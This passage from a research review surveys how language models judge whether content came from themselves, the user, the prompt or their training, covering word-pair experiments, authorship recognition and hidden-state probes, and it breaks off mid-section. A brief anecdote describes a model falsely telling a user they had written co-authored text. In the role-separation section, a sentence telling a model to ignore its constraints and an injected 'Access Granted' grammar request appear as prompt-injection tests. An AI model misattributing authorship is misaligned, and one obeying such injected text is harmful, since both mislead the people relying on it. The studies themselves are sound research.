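In the first experiment, with 3,456 trials, the models judged each word right after copying or producing it, doing all four steps either in one reply or in four separate turns. Every model called all its own words "internal". This means little by itself, because a model that always answered "internal" would also score perfectly on those words.

Results varied on the given words, which serve as the check. Llama 3.3 correctly labelled 94% of them "external" when it did the whole task in one reply, and all of them when it took separate turns. Gemma 3 12B correctly labelled only 48% in separate turns, wrongly marking about half of the given words as its own.

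Many of the errors began before the judgement, when the model failed to copy the word in the message. Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. For example, the message might contain "thread" and "needle", but the model reports the second word as "cotton". If it then answers "internal", it is wrong about the word in the message but right about the word it wrote. Reading hallucinations were the strongest predictor of wrong judgements about given words, and Ranjan and colleagues conclude that source judgement was largely intact when the models copied correctly.

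That conclusion doesn't hold for Gemma 3 12B:

| Gemma 3 12B, given words | All steps in one reply | Separate turns |
|---|---|---|
| Copied correctly | 53 of 144 | 129 of 144 |
| Judged correctly, out of those copied correctly | 53 of 53 | 69 of 129 |

In separate turns, the model copied far better but judged sources little better than chance. Ranjan and colleagues report 91% accuracy for the words this model copied correctly, but that figure is a prediction from a regression across all six models. The raw accuracy is 67% (122 of 182). Accuracy may have dropped because, by the time the question came, every word had appeared in one of the model's own replies, whoever had supplied it.

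### Judging after a block of pairs

In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half of them with given words, before answering any questions. Each question showed the first word of a pair and asked whether its partner had been external or internal. The researchers ran 200 conversations for each combination of model, number of pairs and feedback condition, which produced 72,000 judgements.

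| | Given words called "external" (right) | Own words called "external" (wrong) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| With feedback | 57% | 43% | 57% |

Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of the given words and only 38% of their own, the reverse of the pattern in the first experiment. But the table shows that they answered "external" most of the time for both kinds of word. This bias alone would make them more accurate on given words than on their own, even if they could not tell the two apart.

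The d′ values show the same pattern. Without feedback, most models had a d′ of about 0, except Llama 3.3, which averaged 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. Its real ability was probably higher, because the researchers adjusted the scores to avoid infinite values, and with only five words of each kind, the adjustment limits d′ to about 2.8 even for perfect performance.

Llama 3.3 therefore accounts for much of the models' average success. A d′ of 2 with no bias towards either answer corresponds to about 84% correct on both kinds of word. If Llama 3.3 scored that, the other five models would average 75% on given words and 29% on words they generated, or 52% overall.

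The leaning was most extreme in the lower-precision version of Gemma 3 27B. Without feedback, it called all of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 conversations and all of them "internal" in the other 24. It seems to have chosen one answer for its own words in each conversation instead of judging each word separately.

Copying errors do not explain the poor results this time. Without feedback, the models were right about 79% of the given words they had copied correctly and 68% of those they had not, so removing the copying errors would raise the score only slightly.

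### What feedback changed

In half of the conversations, each new message began with feedback on the previous answer. During the test phase, the feedback named the correct source of the last word. On average, it removed the models' bias towards answering "external" but did not change overall accuracy. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the feedback recalibrated how the models judged their own words and did more than shift their response criterion. The average results look like a criterion shift, although individual models changed in different ways.

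After 10 pairs, Llama 3.3's d′ rose from 2.0 to 2.3, but its confidence became misleading. Confidence distinguished its correct judgements from its wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.34.

Ranjan and colleagues attribute Llama 3.3's low score to differences in confidence between the two kinds of word, so the score doesn't mean that the model was generally surest when it was wrong. Suppose a model judges five of its own words with a confidence of 4 and gets them all right, then judges five given words with a confidence of 6 and gets four right. Its one error has higher confidence than most of its correct answers, and the AUC is 0.22, even though its confidence never varies within either kind of word. Among given words alone, the link between confidence and accuracy in Llama 3.3 became stronger with feedback.

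With feedback after 10 pairs, Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.95, so it tended to call given words "internal" and its own words "external". This could mean that it had some evidence about the source but attached the wrong label to it.

Part of the effect could also come from the model repeating the label given in the previous feedback. If five words of each kind come in random order, a word has the same source as the one before it only four times in nine (44%), so a model that always repeated the last label would have a d′ of about −0.3. This would explain only part of the reversal.

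Feedback also made reading hallucinations more common, multiplying their odds by 3.7 when there were 10 pairs. Because each piece of feedback made the messages longer and more complicated, the experiment cannot show whether the correction or the extra text caused the harm.

Across all the models, confidence in the second experiment was almost unrelated to accuracy. Within a conversation, average confidence on correct and incorrect judgements differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. The best predictor of confidence was which model gave the rating.

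### Whether the theory of the cues explains the results

Ranjan and colleagues see their results as support for Johnson and Raye's theory. If given words carry more perceptual and contextual detail, a model that can no longer look up the answer should do better on them, and the models did.

The near-zero d′ values are a serious problem for this reading. If the words models were given carried more useful detail, models should have been able to tell them from their own words, and most could not. The leaning towards "external" resembles the externalising bias in people, which the theory attributes to the belief that one would remember producing something oneself, but nobody has shown that models rely on such a belief. In the first experiment, the models mostly leaned towards "internal", so the direction depends on how the conversation is arranged. People's leaning also varied with the task when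 they heard and imagined words.

It is also unclear what extra detail a given word would have. A person who hears a word can remember the speaker's voice, but a language model receives given words and its own words as the same kind of token. In this task, the model wrote both kinds of word in its replies, so role markers alone could not separate them. The decisive evidence was whether the second place in one earlier message held a word or a blank.

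That message was still in the conversation during the test, so the failure could be in reading a long and repetitive transcript. However, the models ran with the software's default limits on context length. If any default was shorter than the conversation, the software would have cut off the earliest pairs and left the model to guess about them.

Related words also affected people and models differently. When people hear several related words, another related word can come to mind so easily that they later believe they heard it. The models copied words slightly more reliably when the pairs were related. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that a related word is close to what the model would have predicted anyway, which helps it to reproduce the word exactly. However, the result depends on relatedness ratings that the models themselves gave, sometimes after miscopying the word.

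The same kind of misattribution can happen in ordinary use. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes a long session in which a user and a model wrote a text together. The model then told the user, "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section", as if it had contributed nothing. This is a single case, but if the model repeated the claim in a summary carried into the next session, that session would begin with a false record of who wrote what.

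### Features that stand in for the source

Other researchers have changed one feature of a conversation at a time to find out how models tell whose text is whose. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied how models distinguish system instructions from user messages. Both come from outside the model, so in research on people this would be called external source monitoring.

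The researchers first tested a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to prioritise system instructions. The system instructions told the model to refuse certain requests. The researchers then added a sentence telling it to ignore these constraints, either in the user's message or in the system instructions. A model that attended to the source should respond differently in the two cases. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system. The original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively, so it was more sensitive to the source.

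In the main experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the user's message could be either an instruction or material to work on. For example, the system might ask the model to classify a question as factual, opinion-based or hypothetical. If the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the right response was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. The trained model also did much better on a different task, checking for a password while ignoring any instructions in the user's message.

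The model had partly learned a shortcut, choosing which instruction to follow by the type of task. In one case, the system message told it to check whether the user's message contained a password, and the user asked it to check the grammar of "Access Granted". It checked the grammar and replied "Access Granted". Grammar checking resembled the tasks in system messages during training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's responses barely changed. A model that relied on the source should have switched to the other instruction.

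People also use content in this way, and in both cases the inference works as long as sources keep to their usual material.

Adding swapped examples to the training data weakened this shortcut but exposed another, in which the model treated whatever came nearest the start of the text as the system's instruction. When the researchers put general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" before the real instruction, the model often followed the user instead. In one test, its success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. The same remarks did much less harm when placed after the instruction.

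The meaning of the remarks might have distracted the model, so the researchers also tried inserting meaningless tokens. In another version, they left the text as it was and changed only the numbers that mark each token's position. Both changes weakened the model's tendency to treat the system's words as instructions, so distance from the start was enough to produce the effect.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models rely on such shortcuts because the tokens that mark roles are a weak signal. A long text contains only a few of them, and models see little text in that format before chat training. To strengthen the signal, they change the position numbers of the tokens. Normally, if the last token of the system message has position 8, the user's message starts at position 9. In their method, it starts at 9 plus a fixed gap, such as 512, so the position of every token in the user's message helps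 indicate its role. They then train the model with these altered positions.

On the original training data, the method raised Llama 3's success from 33% to 62% on the test where it helped most, but only from 33% to 37% on another. On a third test, success fell from 90% to 85%. Gemma 2 9B improved on two of the four tests and was already almost perfect on the others. Performance on ordinary password checks stayed about the same.

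The altered positions work much like the stored labels that Johnson and colleagues rejected as an explanation of human memory. A developer can label every token in a model's input this way.

### Asking who wrote a message

Some newer models do use role markers to identify their own messages. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same short text into a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message or a system message, then asked the model who had written it. The researchers wrote the texts as neutral descriptions, so the models could not recognise their own style. The correct answer depended only on the assigned role.

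Seven of the 25 open models passed, meaning they answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for the assistant's message than for either of the others. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Some passes were much weaker. In a later run, LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B answered "you" for 24% of the assistant's messages and 5% of the user's. Success was unrelated to scores on a graduate-level science test and only moderately related to a model's total size.

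The result also depended on the layout of the conversation. In the main test, the message in question came first, which is unusual for an assistant. Gemma 4 31B failed that test but recognised its own messages when they came after a user's request.

A small formatting detail can matter as much as the role marker. The software for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues removed the block and had the model answer without reasoning, the probability of "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. When the model could reason before answering, it still attributed 63% of them to itself.

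The researchers also tested whether models act on the source when nobody asks about it. In a number-guessing game, one message announces that its writer has chosen the secret number. If the model wrote that message, it should reply "Go ahead", and if the user wrote it, the model should make a guess. Both versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Qwen3.8-27B, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash chose the right role in every finished game of a short trial. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B and a small model from Xiaomi, which had both passed when asked directly about the source, acted as if they had chosen the number almost regardless of who had written the message.

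GLM-5.3-Flash identified only 38% of its own messages as its own in one run of the direct question, but it played the game perfectly. A direct question can therefore underestimate how well a model uses the source, or overestimate it, as with EXAONE.

### Recognising one's own writing by its style

Role markers don't help when a user pastes in a document that the model wrote in another conversation. The model would have to recognise its writing from the wording, much as someone might recognise their own handwriting on a note they have forgotten writing. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this "amnesic authorship attribution" because it does not involve remembering the act of writing. In its test, a model reads one text of its own and one by another author, has to say which is its own, and then has to match two new texts to the same authors.

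Earlier studies disagree about whether models can tell their own output from that of people or other models. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that models sometimes could, and that training made them very good at it. Models that were better at recognising their own text also tended to prefer it. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found no consistent ability, because the models picked the answer they considered best. This makes some apparent successes hard to interpret, since a model that likes its own writing most will seem to recognise it.

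Chat training may help language models recognise their own text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites a study by Ackerman and others in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B did so in several tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found that most of them rarely claimed any text as their own. When asked whether they had written a text, most scored below 90%. If one text in ten is a model's own, it could score 90% by always answering "no", so even a score that high would not be evidence of recognition. The word-pair results have the same problem, except that here the models were biased towards disowning texts. When asked which of the ten models had written a text, they did about as well as chance.

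A model can respond differently to its own writing even when it cannot say that it wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models were less uncertain about the next word when reading their own text than when reading text by other models. The difference remained when all the models were told to write as a pirate or a scientist. Llama 3.1 70B was least uncertain when it both wrote and read the text as its default assistant character, and more uncertain when it wrote as one character and read as another.

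Text that is easy for a model to predict is more likely to be its own, so low uncertainty could serve as a cue to the source. Mental effort works in the opposite direction in people, since more effort suggests that a memory came from their own thinking.

How surprising a model finds a text is a limited cue to whether the model wrote it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) scored summaries of news articles by how surprising each one was to a model, on the assumption that the model would find its own summaries less surprising than those written by people. For Llama models, this did not reliably beat chance unless the scoring included the prompt that produced the summary. Summaries by both people and models contain names and events that are hard to predict without the article.

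The newest study, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), tests the broader ability to identify who wrote a given text. Thirty-four models from 11 companies wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five leading models then tried to name the model behind each text, without a list of candidates or web access.

| Model judging | Company right (texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) | Company right (texts from the other eight) | Exact model right (all texts) |
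|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The three best models recognised the house style of the largest companies almost every time. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" whatever the text was, so some of their correct answers were default guesses.

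Naming the exact model was much harder. Opus 5.5 was right about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025 and none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. Desai and colleagues found that success depended on how long a model had been public. This suggests that the judges rely on what they learned in training about other models' writing. If so, a model would be badly placed to recognise its own writing, because its main training happens before any of that writing is public.

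The models also explained their answers, associating GPT with hedged claims and a reluctance to invent details, Claude with understated endings and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with strings of adjectives and invented quotations. They attributed most of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Anthropic has accused both models' developers of training on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance.

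A model's explanation of its answer does not always identify what produced the answer. When Opus 5.5 judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, it sometimes cited a date in the text as evidence that the text predated language models. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated texts to 2026, no more than four of its answers to either question changed, about as many as when they reran the same prompt.

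Desai and colleagues also asked the models to judge separately who had supplied the ideas in a text and who had written the prose. In a similar task, people who had worked with a chatbot often claimed its ideas as their own when they had written the sentence themselves. On stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas 98% of the time, Opus 5.5 64% and Gemini 4 Argon 30%. The comparison is loose, because the people had to remember a collaboration, whereas the models only had to notice features of a finished text. The models also had more evidence, because they judged whole stories and the people judged single sentences.

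In an early run, the researchers used Claude Code, a programming tool that gives the model some information about the account holder. When the model had to name the author of a text that the account holder had written, it quoted their email address. If it had given only the name, nobody could have told from the answer whether the model had used the style of the text or the account information in its context window. The researchers then ran nearly all their queries without account details.

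## What hidden states reveal about recalled and supplied content

A model's hidden states may hold information about where a word came from that the model doesn't report when asked. Researchers with access to its weights can examine those states while it answers. If recalled and supplied content leave reliably different patterns there, the model might use the difference to judge a word's source, as people use the vividness of a memory. The model must also be able to use the difference when it makes that judgement, but most research so far concerns only whether the patterns differ reliably.

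### Running a model with and without a document

Yu and colleagues adapted Johnson's theory into a method they call Computational Reality Monitoring. They run a model on the same request with and without a document in the prompt, and measure how the document changes the hidden states. They expect a document from the model's training data to change the hidden states differently from one the model was not trained on.

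At each layer, they take the hidden state of the last token in both runs and subtract one from the other. The result is a list of several thousand numbers, which they reduce to a single score:

score_ℓ = (h_ℓ^c − h_ℓ^0) · v_ℓ

Here h_ℓ^c is the hidden state at layer ℓ with the document, h_ℓ^0 is the hidden state without it, and v_ℓ is a direction of length 1. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Suppose each hidden state had only three numbers and the difference between the two states was (0.6, 0.8, 0). The length of this difference is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, but its score along the direction (0, 1, 0) is 0.8, because only the second number counts. A difference of (1, 0, 0) has the same length but a score of 0.

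For each layer, the researchers collected the differences for 100 documents and chose the direction along which those differences varied most. A simple classifier then combined the scores from 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model, to predict whether a document had been in the training data.

The documents were 128-token Wikipedia passages from a collection called WikiMIA. For each model, the researchers used 125 passages from before March 2017, which they counted as training data, and 125 from after February 2018, which they counted as new. Across nine versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, hidden states distinguished the two groups with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods that use only the probability the model assigns to the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Comparing the model's two outputs, by their meaning and by the probabilities of their words, gave an average of only 0.58.

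Much of this advantage comes from using hidden states at all, and less from comparing two runs. The table shows the AUC for three of the models.

| What the classifier used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B (chat version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the text | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Hidden state for the document alone | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Length of the difference between runs | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
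| Score along one direction, selected layers | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Score along one direction, all layers | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Averaged over all nine models, the AUC was 0.57 for the likelihood of the text, 0.76 for the hidden state of the document alone, 0.81 for the length of the difference and 0.84 for the scores from two runs. But matching each older passage with a newer one on a similar topic lowered the AUC for length in Mistral-7B from 0.93 to 0.58, while the directional scores stayed at 0.84, so length seems to have reflected mostly the topic.

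The paper gives two figures for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.78 and 0.96, in different places, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The most likely reason is that the main analysis used 12 selected layers and the later one used all 32, but Mistral-7B did worse with all its layers, and one table lists the higher Llama figure with a count of 11 layers. The lower figure puts Llama among the models on which the method works worst, and the higher one puts it among the best, so the study is weak evidence about how families of models differ.

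The researchers also tried using the labels to choose each direction, which raised the AUC to between 0.97 and 0.98 for these three models. These figures are probably too high, because the 100 passages whose labels they used were among the 250 on which they tested the classifier.

### Adding noise to the hidden states

To find out which layers the scores depend on, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states in both runs. Noise in layer 6 of the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B reduced the AUC from 0.95 to 0.65. Noise of the same strength in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, its most informative layer, reduced it by only 0.001.

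The researchers suspected that Llama spreads the information over many layers, so they added noise to layers 25 to 31 together. The AUC fell by 0.021, which they describe as about 20 times the effect of disturbing one layer. But they used stronger noise for this comparison. At the original strength, disturbing the whole block also reduced the AUC by only 0.001. The larger drop is about the same size as the variation between test rounds (0.019), so the evidence that Llama spreads the information is weak.

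Noise in roughly the first eight layers reduced the AUC by 0.26 to 0.41 in all three models tested. Later layers build on these, so noise in the early ones probably disrupts most of what a model does with a text. This may also explain the large effect at Qwen's layer 6. The clearest specific effect was in Mistral-7B, where noise in layers 14 to 22 reduced the AUC by 0.045. The researchers measured how well their classifier still worked, but did not test whether the noise changed which source the model relied on.

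### What the classifier may be detecting

Yu and colleagues use presence in the training data as a proxy for recall, so even a perfect classifier would not show which source an answer came from. A more basic problem is that the two groups of WikiMIA passages differ in date. Newer passages may describe different events and people or follow different conventions, and a classifier could rely on any of these differences. Matching passages by topic removes only some of them.

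The labels are also doubtful because the models' training data may well have included the passages from after February 2018 too. All nine models came out in 2024, and developers commonly train on Wikipedia. If so, the classifier separated older passages from newer ones, or passages that appeared more often in the training data from ones that appeared less often.

The method also worked on book excerpts, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97. The researchers compared books from a known training collection with books missing from it, and the two groups might again differ in other ways.

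On a third collection, MIMIR, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55, no better than chance. The paper describes this test in two incompatible ways. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the training documents and the new ones coming from different collections, but they also describe both groups as Wikipedia articles of a similar kind. The second description fits the result better, since documents from different collections should be easier to tell apart. If it is correct, the method failed on the test that best isolated whether a document had been in the training data.

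Yu and colleagues built a prototype that checks a request in about a quarter of a second and flags unusual scores. They tested it on 100 requests, 50 of which included passages they counted as training data. It flagged 12 requests, so it missed at least 38 of the 50 it was meant to catch.

### Attention to the document and the feed-forward layers

Other researchers look for an answer's source within a single run by examining the two parts of each model layer. The attention part lets a token draw on earlier tokens. It is made up of units called attention heads, and Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them across all its layers. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, and many researchers think it stores much of what the model has learned. An answer taken from the prompt should then depend more on attention, and a recalled answer more on the feed-forward parts.

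Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, turned this idea into two scores. The context score measures how closely a new token resembles the parts of the document that the model attended to. For each attention head, the researchers average the last-layer hidden states of the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention, then compute the cosine similarity between this average and the new token's hidden state. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

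The memory score measures how much the feed-forward part changes the model's prediction of the next word. Sun and colleagues calculate it by comparing the predictions just before and just after the feed-forward part. They get these predictions with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from any layer into a rough prediction. Suppose a document says that a meeting is on Thursday. If the top prediction is "Thursday" before the feed-forward part and "Monday" after it, the score is high, and the model may have replaced information from the document with information learned in training.

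The researchers tested both scores on responses in which people had marked statements the document did not support. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score for faithful responses than for unfaithful ones. In the later layers, the feed-forward parts changed the predictions more in unfaithful responses. The model more often lost information after attending to it than failed to attend to it.

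To detect unfaithful responses, Sun and colleagues combined the scores:

risk = α × (memory scores) − β × (context scores)

with positive weights α and β. This has the same form as the calculation in the example with two human cues, where detail counted in favour of "perceived" and effort counted against it. On two collections of responses from three Llama models, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 and from 0.67 to 0.84. On the first collection, the best rival method was only 0.02 to 0.04 behind. The version that did best on most tests also used a separate model to compare the text of the response with the text of the document, so part of its success does not come from the internals of the model that wrote the response.

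The AUC here measures how well the scores detect unfaithful responses, but a faithful response can still come from the model's weights. If a model recalls "Thursday" and the document also says Thursday, the new token will closely resemble a token in the document, so the context score may be high even though the model did not rely on the document. The scores are therefore most useful when the document and the model's memory disagree.

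### Good documents and misleading ones

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used the same two scores to test whether a model's internals distinguish a good document from a misleading one. They gave models trivia questions with either a correct document, a copy in which a wrong answer replaced the right one, or an unrelated document. Llama 3 8B answered 71% of the questions correctly with no document, 89% with the correct one and 36% with the altered one.

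The researchers rescaled the memory score and subtracted it from the context score. Averaged over four models, the difference was higher for the correct document than for the altered one in 79% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave a higher rating with the correct document in only about 20% of cases.

The 20% figure exaggerates the gap, because the researchers counted a case as a success only if the rating for the correct document was strictly higher. A model that always answered 95 would score 0%. The low figure probably means the models often gave both documents the same rating. Even so, their internals responded differently to the two documents, and their stated confidence mostly did not reflect this difference.

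The memory score is also hard to interpret on its own. Sun and colleagues found that it was higher when a model departed from an accurate document. Liu and colleagues used it on questions without documents, expecting that a model that drew more on its stored knowledge would be more confident in its answer. A classifier that used the score to predict whether answers were correct had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77 on trivia questions, but only 0.54 to 0.56 on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. A large change in the feed-forward part could mean that the model is retrieving a fact or overriding one, so the score would be a poor cue to source unless the model could also distinguish the two.

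### Probes trained on answers with a known source

An airline's chatbot that tells a customer about a refund rule may have read the rule in the company's policy or produced it from its weights. In a real case of this kind, Air Canada was held liable for false information its chatbot had given. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to predict which of the two sources an answer came from.

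Earlier probes mostly learned from prompts that contradict the model's training, so they might detect the conflict instead of the source. Brink and colleagues avoided conflicts by giving each answer only one available source. They started with Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply a name, such as a town's, without seeing the passage.

- If the model knew the name, they removed it from the passage and had the model complete a sentence that required it. The model had to recall the name.
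- If the model did not know the name, they left it in the passage and removed a different one. The model had to read the name from the prompt.

This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The probes were scored by macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for the two kinds of answer, so a perfect probe scores 1 and a guessing one about 0.5. Once the model had produced the first token of its answer, the simplest probe, which used only the last layer, scored 0.84, and probes that combined several layers scored 0.91 to 0.93. Once the model had finished writing the name, the best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96.

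Classifiers given only the text of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording carried some information about the answer, but far from enough to determine it. The training and test passages came from different articles, so the probes could not rely on memorised articles.

The probes could have succeeded by detecting whether a name was familiar, because the model had learned every recalled name and none of the supplied ones. Familiarity indicates a name's source in this dataset but not in general. However, the probes also worked on prompts that contradict facts the model has learned. In these cases, the true answer is familiar to the model whether it responds from memory or from the prompt. Brink and colleagues report that the probes did better on these prompts than a probe trained on such prompts.

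The probes also identified the source correctly 92% to 99% of the time on two other question sets, SQuAD and WebQuestions. SQuAD normally supplies a passage with each question and WebQuestions does not, so a probe might score well by detecting whether there is a passage.

None of this covers cases where the prompt and the weights both contain the answer, because Brink and colleagues deliberately excluded them. A probe trained on the clear cases will still score these, but there is no independent way to check whether the score is right.

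The researchers also found that using the wrong source raised the models' error rates by up to 70%, but using the right one did not guarantee a correct answer. A chatbot can misread the airline's policy when it relies on it, or happen to be right when it relies on its weights instead.

### Neurons that hold back copying

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of a model that influence whether it uses recalled or supplied content. They studied entropy neurons, units in the feed-forward part of the last layer that mainly change how spread out the model's predictions are and have little effect on which word ranks first. Most of these neurons' output lies in directions that have almost no effect when the model converts the last hidden state into word scores.

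The prompts contradicted the model's training. For example, one contained the false statement that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. The model could answer from the prompt ("Japanese"), answer from its weights ("English") or give another answer. The researchers switched off 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, by fixing each at its average activity. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of 12 other neurons.

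| What Phi-1.5 followed before | Changed to following the prompt, entropy neurons off | Changed to following the prompt, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither source | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The effect was in the predicted direction and larger than for almost all of the random sets, so entropy neurons seem to reduce copying from the prompt. But 99.5% of the answers that followed the weights stayed the same, and most of the changes were in answers that had followed neither source. In Llama 3 8B, 6.2% of those answers switched to following the prompt. The overall change was larger than for only about 91% of random sets in Mistral-7B and 93% in Pythia-1.4B, which is weak evidence.

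These neurons are unlikely to be a source cue. They slightly affect how readily a model copies, as a person's mood might affect how readily they accept a suggestion, but the study doesn't show that their activity records where an answer came from.

### Reading mirage answers from hidden states

*Mirage Probes* tested whether hidden states reveal when a model answers from the wording of a question even though it has received the image.

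The researchers labelled each answer the model gave with an image by comparing it with its answer without the image. They labelled the answer mirage-like if the two agreed and used similar words, and properly based on the image if the model had responded without the image that it could not answer. They left out unclear cases. The labels are estimates, since a model could use the image and still reach the same answer that it would have guessed without it.

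A question's wording can easily reveal whether its answer is mirage-like, so the researchers had another model rephrase each question four times. When one version produced a mirage-like answer and another did not, they used the two answers as a matched pair, with the same image and almost the same question. The table shows how often classifiers trained on these pairs identified the mirage-like answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The two models are Ovis2.5-2B and the much larger Qwen3-32B-VL.

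| Test | Model | Hidden states with the image | Difference between hidden states with and without the image | Wording of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology questions | Ovis | 75% | 97% | 62% |
| Radiology questions | Qwen | 72% | 96% | 59% |
| Academic subjects | Ovis | 65% | 91% | 58% |
| Academic subjects | Qwen | 58% | 79% | 55% |
| Expert medical questions | Ovis | 68% | 71% | 67% |
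| Expert medical questions | Qwen | 57% | 76% | 45% |

A simple probe on the hidden states did somewhat better than a classifier that read only the answers, although the gap was one point for Ovis on the expert medical questions. Probes on the difference between the two runs did much better, but the labels also came from comparing those runs, which may have given these probes an unfair advantage.

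Without the matched pairs, the classifier that used only the wording was 68% to 82% accurate and beat the simple hidden-state probe on every test. A researcher who skipped the pairing could easily have mistaken a difference in wording for a finding about the model's internal states.

The probes worked best on the radiology questions, and the researchers suggest that this is because there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model behaves as if it had formed an image of its own. In the other, it answers from the text without using the image. The first would be like a listener picturing the spy's document in flames, and the second like a listener reasoning that a spy would want to destroy it.

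To support the distinction, the researchers measured how much the question alone helps a model find the right answer, compared with the prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, based on average log probabilities, the question made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely for academic subjects, 1.3 times as likely for the expert medical questions, and only 0.7 times as likely for radiology. This would mean that radiology mirages come mostly from something other than the text. But training separate probes on questions that did and did not seem to need an image did not make the probes more accurate. The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis and say that their evidence is only correlational.

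### Which signals resemble the human cues

Yu and colleagues match their three measurements to the human cues, pairing the difference in meaning between the two outputs with perceptual detail, the difference in word probabilities with contextual detail, and the shift in hidden states with cognitive operations. These pairings are loose. A person judging a memory does not compare it with what their mind would be like if the event had never happened, and a model answering a user normally runs only once. A developer can make the comparison by running the model a second time, but the model itself cannot.

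Attention to a passage is closer to contextual detail because it links a word to a particular place in the prompt, as remembering the stairs links the neighbour's remark to an occasion. In Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair test, it could have led a model to the earlier message that established the source. But a model can attend to a passage and then lose the information, as Sun and colleagues found. It can also attend to its own earlier words as easily as to the user's, so attention would help identify the source only if the model could also tell whose message it was attending to.

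The exact tokens in a prompt resemble perceptual detail. A name supplied in the prompt has a definite spelling there, whereas a recalled name is not in the context window until the model writes it. This difference could help a model tell the two apart while it is producing the name, and Brink and colleagues' probes worked when the model had written only the first token. Afterwards the name is in the context window either way, so the cue would be much weaker if someone asked about the name's source several messages later.

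The closest match for cognitive operations may be the change that feed-forward layers make to the hidden state, since it reflects what the model adds from its own weights. But these layers process copied words as well as recalled ones, and nobody has shown that a larger change corresponds to more effort.

In all these studies, a classifier outside the model reads the signal, and the model itself may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to change the signal and check whether the model's judgement about the source changes too. In related work, researchers have steered models between using the prompt and using their memory, but that changes which source a model uses and not necessarily what it would say about the source.

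Probe results can also overstate how much information hidden states hold beyond the visible answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, when models generate text in the usual way, ten simple features of the visible answer matched or outperformed hidden-state probes. The researchers therefore designed a task in which an answer's text gives no clue to whether it is correct. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions are the correct answers to other questions, so a classifier that sees only the proposed position scores exactly 0.5.

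On short paths, a probe of the hidden states scored 0.70 and a measure based on the model's own verdict scored 0.59, so the hidden states held some information missing from the verdict. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the researchers concluded that the model was not concealing anything.

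## Experiments that change a model's internal states

Some researchers have changed a model's hidden states while it runs to find out which signals affect its behaviour. A signal that is easy to detect may have little effect. For example, *From Simulation to Enaction* found patterns in Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states that track how uncertain the model is about the next word, but pushing the hidden states along those patterns hardly changed the uncertainty. Pushing them along a pattern that tracks how surprising the latest word was did change the uncertainty.

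Most of these experiments use an operation called steering:

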